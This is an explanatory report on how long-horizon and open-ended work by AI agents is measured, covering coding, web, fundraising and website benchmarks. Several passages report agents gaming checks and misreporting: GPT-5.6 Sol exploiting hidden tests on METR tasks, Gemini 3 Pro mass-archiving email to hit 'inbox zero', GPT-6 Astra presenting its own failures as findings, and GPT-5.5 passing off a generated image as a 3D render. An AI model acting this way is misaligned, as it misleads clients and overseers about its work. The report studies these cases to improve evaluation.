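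The best evidence comes from programming. In a test called ChainSWE, which Peng and colleagues discuss, agents worked through 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per bug, so the rate did not fall only because every step had to succeed. In the basic setup, almost half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663) involved bugs that the same agents could fix when they started from correct code.

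Another programming test, SWE-Milestone, shows an even larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score in a continuous run was 38%. Peng and colleagues caution that this gap isn't yet a horizon residual, because the separate scores still have to be combined according to the dependencies between milestones. Compounding might explain part of the gap.

In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) argue that web agents repeat themselves and lose track of the goal as page text piles up in their prompts. At every step, the scaffold adds the full structure of the page, often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even if the agent only has to fill in an email address. Gaur and Lane suggest rereading a page only when it changes, though they offer this as a sketch and not a complete system.

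One result they cite is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In a study of a system called AgentFold, agents got lost and reached a limit of 100 turns in about 20% of long tasks, even though their prompts contained only about 7,000 tokens.

How much of this applies to a newsletter depends on how closely its issues are connected. By METR's definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. Twenty-six issues on unrelated subjects are much like 26 separate short tasks. A serial story is closer to a chain of bugs, because a mistake in an early chapter carries over into later ones.

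### Long tasks on the web and the desktop

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks that each involve several live websites. The researchers recruited 248 people to label their own browsing histories, then used GPT-5.4 to join related pieces of browsing into longer tasks. Only 90 of the tasks came from this process. The researchers wrote 30 more based on their own queries, and GPT-5.4 generated the other 80, which people then reviewed. Some tasks are odd combinations, such as one that asks for a recipe for Brussels sprouts, the availability of a green casserole dish and a video about installing part of a dishwasher.

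Each task has about six requirements. A model acting as an automated judge checks each requirement separately against the agent's screenshots and actions. This method agreed with human graders much more closely than a single verdict on the whole run did (Cohen's kappa of 0.85 versus 0.51). In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement on 44.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 33.5%. Both models are now several versions old, so current agents would probably do better.

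One of the hard tasks is quite close to content work. The agent has to find ten popular banana bread recipes, compare them, and combine the three most distinctive into one. The judge checks that the agent compared all ten and that the new recipe has complete instructions, but nobody bakes it.

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* run on mock websites, but they are more intricate. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim in an old-fashioned web portal, using receipts from email, charges from a bank account, and the employee's details from an earlier report. It also has to revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through. The benchmark reports the share of tasks an agent completes in full and a partial score for the checkpoints it passes.

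At launch in June 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Completion rates fell sharply on tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer.

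Scores have roughly doubled since then. Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard on 5 December 2026, completing 44.3% of tasks with a partial score of 77.7%. Another entry for the same model at the same effort setting lists 31.4% completed. Steel.dev, which collects results from several sources, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading, and that developers often use their own settings. For example, Anthropic's 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a modified version. The leaderboard doesn't break results down by task length, so it's unclear how the newer models do on the longest tasks.

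The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Many OSWorld 2.0 tasks that are easy for people remain difficult for agents, and on freelance projects, which the next section covers, agents' success doesn't fall at all as human time increases.

### Watching and waiting

An agent that runs a newsletter spends much of its calendar time waiting for comments, replies or new subscribers. SentinelBench (Maldaner et al.) tests this kind of work with 100 tasks in ten imitation web apps, including email, a calendar and a video site, where scripted events happen over ten minutes. In one task, the agent must watch a jobs page and apply if a role appears that mentions a certain piece of software.

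In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. Another 39 depend on a change from the starting state, such as a post gaining 100 more likes, so the agent has to remember the original number.

The researchers compared two tools for waiting. With "sleep", the agent pauses for a set time and then checks again, much as OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes an agent on a timer. With "wait_for", the agent names a condition, and software monitors the page and wakes the agent when the condition seems to be met. Across three models, agents completed between 46% and 75% of the tasks.

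When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them when it waited with the sleep tool and 69% when it used wait_for. The sleep tool also cost about ten times as much ($4.65 compared with $0.48). A new blogger may wait days for a comment. Checking every minute would be expensive, but checking once a day would leave a reader's question unanswered until the next morning.

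### What the time horizon leaves out

Building a website is fairly similar to the tasks used to measure the time horizon, but writing essays and talking to readers are not. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but started from different levels, and it expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So there is no way to convert a 16-hour horizon for software into one for essays.

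The tasks also need no background knowledge of a particular project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how well an agent can build up or use the kind of knowledge that the editor of an established publication has, such as what its readers complained about last year. In January, METR (2026) pointed out that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, whereas all of its own tasks are self-contained.

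A November 2026 test suggests that the difference still matters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its own employees.

Timing people also works only if they can finish the task. METR could pay skilled writers to produce an article and time them. Timing how long they take to gain 500 subscribers would be much harder, because that depends on the readers as well as the writer, and some very good writers would never reach 500.

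## Open-ended goals: how work without a correct answer is graded

An open-ended task has no single correct result and no fixed end point. Running a newsletter is one example, since the next issue could always be better or reach more people. Designing a logo also has no single correct result, but it ends when the designer hands over the file. Most tests of open-ended work use tasks that end, like the logo, because graders need a finished piece of work to look at.

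A test that ends when the agent delivers its work would miss a known weakness. Tekofsky reports that the AI Village's agents stayed on task longer by late 2025, but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious things.

Researchers grade this kind of work in five main ways. The table shows how each might apply to an agent's newsletter.

| Method | What a grader might look at | What the grader could miss |
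|---|---|---|
| End state | Whether the issue is online and its links work | Whether it is worth reading |
| Written criteria | Whether it covers three stories, cites sources and stays under 1,000 words | Any fault that isn't on the list |
| Comparison with professional work | Whether an editor would accept it in place of a freelancer's issue | Everything after delivery, such as readers' replies |
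| Results in the world | Subscribers or income | How much came from luck, outside help or an existing audience |
| Simulated business | Money in the bank after a simulated year | How real readers would behave |

### Checking the end state

In the simplest method, a program inspects the files, pages or records that the agent leaves behind. This takes little effort to run and treats every agent alike. But someone has to define success precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and an agent can then meet the definition without doing the work. Tekofsky recounts that Gemini 3 Pro, given the goal of reaching "inbox zero", archived all its email at once. A program that counted the messages left in the inbox would have marked the goal as met.

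Agents can also exploit the checker. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

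Agents may do best at work that a program can check. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analysis on LessWrong, cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents are strongest on programming tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It also cites METR's suggestion that agents do better on the MirrorCode benchmark than on METR's own tasks either because MirrorCode has precise, checkable specifications or because AI companies already train their models on similar tasks. In either case, a high score on checkable work would be a poor guide to how well an agent writes essays.

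Partial credit makes scores harder to interpret. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This is probably a partial-credit score, because it is close to the partial-credit score of the top agent on the public leaderboard and far above that agent's completion rate.

### Scoring against written criteria

A rubric is a list of things the work should contain or achieve. A person or a model checks each item, and the score is usually the share of items met. For example, APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a model checks each answer against a list of facts. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) considers this method reasonable because the facts are fairly objective.

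The best APEX-Agents score was 30% in February 2026. By September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%. Mercor has moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, so some of the rise may come from changes to the test.

Work can meet most of the items it is graded on and still be far from usable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the items. Epoch would have rejected their work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

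One reason is that the agents may be meeting the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader will catch this kind of mistake only if the rubric has an item for it or the grader understands the experiment well enough to notice.

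The set of tasks can also change as agents improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered makes a benchmark's average score rise more slowly than the agents' abilities.

### The Remote Labor Index

Graders can compare the agent's work with a professional's instead of checking it against a list of criteria. Some website benchmarks use a looser version, in which people vote for the better of two pages. In early trials for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that detailed criteria often weren't enough, because a design could technically meet them and still fall short of professional standards. So they had human judges assess whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

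The Remote Labor Index (RLI) has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including video, architecture, graphic design, audio and data analysis. Most come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. Every project includes the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

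The projects represent over 6,000 hours of human work worth more than $140,000. The freelancers reported a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. One of the longest public examples, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

An agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. Judges then compare its work with the professional's and give one of three ratings:

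1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three judges rate each project and the majority decides. RLI reports 94.4% agreement between judges, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each failed 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

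The automation rate counts terrible work and work that nearly passes equally as failures, which matters because so many projects fail. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also have judges compare two agents' versions of the same project, and convert the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point difference means 10-to-1 odds that judges will prefer the higher-rated agent's version. The ratings showed newer models steadily improving even though almost all their work was still unacceptable.

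Another of their measures, which they call autoflation, is the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects if each goes to the cheapest human or agent that can complete it. Suppose one project costs $200 and another $800 when people do them. If an agent can do the first for $20 but fails the second, the total falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. An agent that completes many cheap projects could therefore have a fairly high automation rate but hardly reduce the total cost.

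In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, a commercial product, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes with "child-like" drawings or models, and 35.7% were incomplete, with some projects in both groups. The successes were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which are fairly close to what a small publisher needs.

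By July 2026, the best rate had reached 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 followed at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These are still the newest published scores, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so current agents would probably do better.

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the judges probably finished the set.

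Treating the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5's completion rate. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, which is too small a difference to tell which is better.

The score depends heavily on which projects are chosen. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, also has experts compare the work of models and professionals, but its tasks are mostly research and writing and take people about seven hours. According to Brand and Burnham, in February 2026 the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional 74% of the time, while the best RLI score was about 4%. A newsletter is much closer to the GDPval tasks than to the RLI projects, so it would be wrong to conclude from the RLI that agents can do only 16% of content work.

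Both benchmarks leave out much of what comes after the writing. In each, the agent gets all the necessary information at the start and delivers the work once, with no questions or feedback in between. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that take time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank higher in search results). Excluding them is a reasonable way to keep a test manageable, but building an audience also takes time to evaluate.

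### Why the two rounds are hard to compare

The best RLI score rose more than sixfold in about nine months. But the agents in the later round also had far more time, money and software.

| | First round, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | One hour | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | Mainly a command-line or a screen-based set-up | Claude Code or Codex, with computer use added |
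| Software | Little relevant software installed | Over 30 professional applications |

The one-hour limit comes from Brand and Burnham, who thought the first round probably understated what the models could do. It may well have, but a better set-up alone didn't produce a big jump. Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 3.75% of the projects, even though the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software before testing it.

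The July round also added a second agent as a critic. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center found that this improved the results.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 also partly reflects a difference in budgets. The Center gave Fable 5 three times as much because it costs more per token, and set the limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them. This is a fair test of what each model can do, but it is less useful for showing which gives a client more for $50. The July ranking also doesn't include an older model run in the new scaffold, which would be needed to separate the effect of better models from that of better set-ups.

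### Why the automated judge failed

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both versions of a project in the relevant applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The researchers calibrated the judge on four earlier agents by adjusting a single threshold until its overall pass rate matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then used it on two models that were not part of the calibration.

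| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's. Performance had risen about two to two and a half times since the earlier agents, but anyone relying on the automated judge would have thought it had risen more than fivefold.

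It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). The Center concludes that an automated judge can help track relative progress but can't establish how much work an agent can do.

One of GPT-5.5's projects called for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures, called renders, of a redesigned bathroom. Renders normally come from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted that as the render. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes to discover this. Agents are still weak at operating professional software, so an automated judge easily misses the same things that the agent it is grading got wrong.

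This helps to explain why calibration on earlier models didn't hold. If an agent's bad work also looks bad, a judge can grade it well by appearance. As models get better at producing attractive images, that stops working, and a threshold based on the older work passes too much bad work.

The new scaffold's critic may also have contributed, though the Center doesn't suggest this. Agents revised their work until this other AI agent approved it. They may have fixed the faults that an AI reviewer notices and left the ones it overlooks, which would make the automated judge look more generous even if the judge itself hadn't changed.

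In content work, the equivalent of the faked render would be a confidently written article with plausible links to sources that don't support its claims. A judge would have to open the sources to find out.

### Longer projects weren't harder

METR's time horizon is based on the finding that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the RLI and didn't find it. Each model's success rate was flat or slightly higher on tasks that took people longer.

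The time horizon formula, P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ), can't describe this result sensibly. If the line is flat, *k* is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 50% whatever the horizon, but no model on the RLI comes near that rate. If success rises with human time, *k* is negative, and the "horizon" becomes the task length above which an agent usually succeeds.

The Center's explanation is that different kinds of work are hard for people and for agents. A skilled professional can transcribe music or test a real-time game quickly, but agents can't do either well. Digital art and programming tasks can take a person hours, but current models sometimes finish them in minutes. This matters less in a collection of mostly programming tasks, because the long tasks resemble the short ones.

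The freelancers reported their own hours, often long after doing the work, and errors in those reports would hide part of any real decline in success on longer projects. Brand and Burnham note, though, that the hours correlate well with the freelancers' pay. The best agent also completed only 38 projects, so each length group contains few successes. Even so, the result is a good reason not to estimate an agent's chances on a video or a podcast from the hours it would take a person.

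### Money and readers: the two Village fundraisers

Another approach is to measure how the public responds to an agent's work, for example through donations, subscribers or a radio station's revenue. A lenient grader can't inflate these results, and they also capture the parts of content work that the RLI excludes. However, it is hard to tell what caused them.

The AI Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026. AI Digest had aimed to run the best available models for a similar number of hours each time (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). The 2026 models were much more capable in general, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that they were less capable.

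That conclusion would hold only if circumstances had stayed the same, but at least three things had changed. The agents no longer had viewers helping them in the chat. The audience, which had been the main source of donations the first time, was smaller and less excited. And an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty, since many people were using agents at work.

The total raised is the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who donate and the average donation. If agents persuaded twice as large a share of people to donate but reached only an eighth as many, they would raise a quarter as much at the same average donation, which is roughly the drop from $2,000 to $510. AI Digest hasn't published the reach, donation rate or average donation, so the example shows only that agents can do better work and still raise less money.

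The agents produced more in 2026, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But Tekofsky also describes failures that the audience didn't cause. After spending the previous week talking to other AI agents online, the agents aimed most of their promotion at AIs instead of people. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

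The agents were therefore partly responsible for the smaller audience. An agent that can write a good appeal but sends it to other fundraising agents isn't very good at raising money. The totals can't show how much of the difference came from poor targeting and how much from people losing interest. A fairer test would give an older and a newer model separate campaigns at the same time and under the same conditions, though one generous donor could still decide the result.

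Poor work can also go unnoticed when only the result is measured. The Village agents recruited 39 people for an experiment in 2025, which was a real achievement in outreach. But Tekofsky points out that the experiment had no control condition, so the participants' responses couldn't be compared with anything.

### Simulated businesses

A simulation can still test agents over a long period and score them by money, but without a changing audience. Every agent starts with the same market, and researchers can repeat the test as often as their budget allows.

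CEO-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, puts an agent in charge of a fictional startup for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and writes Python code to handle pricing, marketing, budgets and much else. It must find useful information in messy company databases and adjust as conditions change. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast when customers would leave and how much cash the company would have under different plans.

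Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than their starting balance. All the models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules. Without that program for comparison, ending with more than $1 million might have looked like good management. The Village fundraisers have no such baseline, so it's unclear how much a plain donation page without agents would have raised from the same viewers.

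Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates a smaller business. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. The score has no maximum, which suits an open-ended goal better than a percentage does but makes it hard to say whether $8,000 is good.

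The main weakness of both tests is that their customers are programmed. An agent can do well by working out the simulation's rules, which may differ from how real people behave. This is probably a smaller problem for vending machines than it would be for a newsletter. A programmer can write a plausible rule for how many people buy a drink when the price goes up 10%, but nobody has a good rule for how many will keep reading a newsletter about AI consciousness.

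### Agents that believe they are being tested

All five methods rely on the agent working in much the same way whether or not it is being tested. There are signs that agents increasingly mistake real settings for tests. In early 2025, Village agents sometimes mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. Tekofsky reports that by the end of the year they more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro was on the live internet and had the date right when it wrote in its reasoning, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation."

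An agent's belief that it is being tested could distort the results differently depending on whether the belief is true. In a benchmark or a simulated business, it is true, and the agent might work more carefully than usual or look for whatever the grader rewards, such as the hidden tests that GPT-5.6 Sol targeted. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it would behave with real subscribers. In a field deployment, the belief is false, and the agent might treat real people as part of an exercise. It could invent a quotation or send a thousand unwanted emails because it thinks there are no real readers to harm.

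It is hard to tell how often any of this happens, because a remark about a simulation doesn't show that the agent acted on it. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1's memory included a long list of discussion threads to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky found that Gemini 3.1 had originally noticed agents talking in circles on social media for AIs, and had sensibly marked those threads so that it wouldn't waste time on them. It added the mention of a simulation only later, when it condensed its notes.

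## Building websites

A website can be judged by whether it exists, works and serves someone, and meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the next. A site *exists* once a browser can open it. It *works* if its functions do what the client asked for, including functions with no visible result, such as storing a subscriber's address. It *serves* someone if people use it for their own purposes. Most website benchmarks measure whether a site works, while determining whether it serves anyone requires a field deployment.

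Building a site involves understanding the request, designing the pages, writing the code, setting up data storage and logins, testing in a browser, putting the site online and keeping it working. By late 2026, the best agents could usually take a small site from request to browser testing without help. There is less evidence on how well agents put sites online and maintain them, but they seem to do worse at both.

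### Testing agents that click through a site

Early website benchmarks compared a generated page with a reference picture. *WebCraftBench* (2026) notes that this method can give credit for functions that no user could reach. *WebGen-Bench* (2025) instead had a testing agent, a model controlling a browser, use the finished site.

WebGen-Bench has 101 written requests and 647 test cases. Each test case gives an action and its expected result. For instance, the action might be to submit a sign-up form and the result a confirmation message. The testing agent performs the action and answers yes, partial or no, and a partial result earns half credit:

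accuracy = (yes + ½ × partial) / total

A partial answer counts as half a yes, so a model with 300 yes answers and 100 partial ones would score 350 / 647, or 54%. The best combination in May 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in the Bolt.diy scaffold, scored 27.8%.

*WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same requests. In October 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8%. On another test, Cookie-Bench, Opus 5 received 97.8 out of 100 for functionality. The two tests differ in both tasks and grading. Cookie-Bench's testing agent has no list of functions to check. It plans its own clicks, so it can easily miss a button that doesn't work, and then scores the site as a whole.

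*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), from the company Vals AI, is closer to commissioning a complete site. An agent receives a short, non-technical description of a web application and has up to five hours to build it, with a database, a test email server and a test version of the payment service Stripe. A testing agent then goes through "workflows", such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and an application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

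In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex led Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) with 61.8%. On 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the same version of the benchmark with 93.8%, taking about 41 minutes and $22 per application. The October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 87.7% for 58 cents per application, less than the $10 to $20 it costs to grade one. GPT-5, which joined the AI Village in August 2025, scores 20.1%.

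Even when 93.8% of workflows pass, a fair number of sites have something broken. The 50 test applications have 473 workflows, or about nine each. If each workflow independently had a 93.8% chance of passing, only about 56% of sites would pass all nine. The real share is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster on a few sites. Even so, Vals AI finds that no model consistently builds applications that pass every test.

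The scaffold also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% in OpenHands, the benchmark's usual scaffold, and 77.5% in Claude Code, but the OpenHands runs cost about four times as much.

These results depend on the testing agent, which can fail a check that the site should pass. Tran and colleagues had people repeat the tests on 18 applications. The human testers agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's standard tester, agreed with them on 86%, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36%. Because even Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with people on about one step in seven, a gap of a point or two between the leading models is little evidence that one builds better websites.

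### From the request to a public address

*Understanding the request* is easier in benchmarks than in real work. Vibe Code Bench's descriptions are written to contain everything needed to pass the tests, whereas real clients leave things out and change their minds. Even so, the most common fault in March 2026 was leaving out a requested feature, which accounted for 46.7% of failed workflows on sites that started. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) is one of the few tests to use vague requests, which the agent has to refine over several rounds.

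*Design* depends on how much the client specifies. Sun and colleagues observe that people without design training describe what a site is for but not how it should look, so models fall back on familiar layouts. Agents do much worse when they must follow an exact design. On the *VISTA Leaderboard*, where agents build sites from finished designs, Claude Fable 5 came first with 0.274 out of 1. The measure is harsh because it multiplies a score for having the right element in the right place by a score for how the element behaves. An agent that got 0.52 on each would score about 0.27.

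Strong models now have little trouble writing code that runs. In Tran and colleagues' tests, every application built by the top five models started. Getting pages to respond properly is harder. *I-WebGenBench* (June 2026), a test of interactive science pages, found that models reliably produced pages that looked complete but had trouble making the controls behave coherently. It didn't include any Claude models, and newer models have come out since.

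Failures in *data storage* are the easiest to miss. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated site whose form accepted an entry and displayed a success notice but stored nothing. Lu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on WebGen-Bench, therefore added database checks. When the WebGen-Agent scaffold ran a Qwen3-Coder model, the site's server responded correctly in 67.2% of tests. The figure fell to 39.6% when the database records also had to show that the data had moved.

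Login problems, such as broken sign-up forms and users who couldn't get the right role, accounted for another 20.4% of failed workflows in March. In a further 14.8%, the site blocked something it should have allowed, most often because the agent had set the database's access rules wrongly. Connecting outside services was harder still. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71.3% of workflows on applications that needed neither email nor payments, but only 29.6% on the seven that needed both. The November leaderboard doesn't give this breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

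Across the 16 models that Tran and colleagues compared, those that more often tested their own sites in a browser scored higher. The correlation was 0.72, and the relationship held after allowing for how long each model worked. This doesn't prove that testing caused the improvement, because better models may be more likely to test.

*Putting the site online* is mostly missing from these benchmarks. Vibe Code Bench starts each application in a sealed container on the tester's machine, which requires some skill with network settings but doesn't involve a hosting account, web address or CAPTCHA. The best evidence on this step comes from the AI Village.

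### Keeping a site working

Clients rarely make only one request. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has 50 projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. The best model in May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 25.1%. Web-Bench ends a project at the first failed task, as if the client would leave after one failure, while a test that continued regardless would represent a client who tolerates any number of failures.

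*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) starts with 32 requests from WebGen-Bench and adds nine more to each, based on features of real websites. The agent keeps working on its own code and never sees its test results. After each added request, a testing agent runs five tests: three of the new feature, one of how it works with an earlier feature, and one repeat of an earlier test. The paper averages results over clients of all temperaments.

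The main score, called the Grade, is a site's value to a client, averaged over all client tolerances between 0 and 1. A client with tolerance *t* continues only while every request so far has scored at least *t*. The site's value to that client is the sum of the scores on the requests they reached, divided by the total number of requests.

Suppose the agent scores 1, 0.6 and 0.8 on three requests. Clients with a tolerance of 0.6 or less see all three, which gives a value of 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. More demanding clients leave after the second, which gives a value of 1.6 / 3, or about 0.53. The Grade is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.53, or about 0.69.

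In October 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, had a Grade of 0.694, and Kimi K3 had 0.684. Agents did consistently worse on making new features work with old ones than on either alone. Runtime errors also became more frequent as the number of requests grew.

Agents struggle partly because they build on their own mistakes, as in the chains of software bugs that Peng and colleagues discuss. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a feature to a sound existing site was easier than building a site from scratch, but seven of nine models did worse when they had to extend sites they had built themselves. The best of these early-2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on the first try 46% of the time.

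*FlowCheck* (2026), a smaller study, used manual checks to test Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial site builder Lovable. Each system built four applications, added a feature, reorganised the code and then changed a feature. The study found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system.

In all these tests, someone asks for each change. A real site can also break when nobody has touched it, for example because a payment service has changed its interface or a certificate has expired. An agent would have to notice such a failure without being told, which a benchmark of ten consecutive requests doesn't test.

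### Voting between two sites

People can also compare sites directly. In LMArena's WebDev Arena, a user typed a request, two anonymous models each built a site, and the user voted for the better one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that the models had to put all their code in one file, which made it hard to include a real database. Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena in November 2025. According to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation* (2025), it also records how a model plans, builds and debugs.

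The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number, chosen so that the numbers together fit all the votes as closely as possible. On the usual scale, the probability that voters prefer model A's site to model B's is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1 / 1.56 of the votes, or about 64%.

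Arena (2026), as the company is now called, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in its HTML category on 4 December 2026, with 1,854 points. The ranking covered 165 models and was based on 218,358 votes. GPT-6.2 Sol was second, 18 points behind. By the formula, voters would choose Astra's site over Sol's only about 53% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on Vibe Code Bench, was 83 points behind Astra and would win about 38% of the time against it.

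Ratings can be compared only within one leaderboard, because the predictions depend on the differences between models' ratings. Adding 500 points to every model would leave the predictions unchanged. The top rating was 1,511 on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) in January 2026, and 1,654 on Arena's overall board in June. These figures aren't comparable with the 1,854 on December's HTML board. The June board counted 391,241 votes, far more than the HTML board did six months later, so the two don't cover the same contests.

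The ratings also don't measure whether either site was good. If both are broken, the less obviously broken one still gets a vote. Epoch AI notes that WebDev Arena showed users applications with errors.

### What voters can't see

Votes are a sensible way to measure taste, since people may find a site ugly or confusing, a fault that a list of functions would miss. But voters see the site only as visitors, and for only one session.

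People who vote on websites can notice a dead button if they press it, but they can't tell that a form has discarded their entry. An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how people can prefer sites whose functions work no better. The researchers collected design techniques from 850 existing websites and gave models the ones relevant to each request. In blind comparisons, people preferred the sites built with this help for all seven models, by margins of 12 to 34 percentage points. For one of those models, GLM-5.3, accuracy on WebGen-Bench, which tests whether a site's functions work, fell from 50.4% to 47.6%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but better functions are unlikely to explain the preference.

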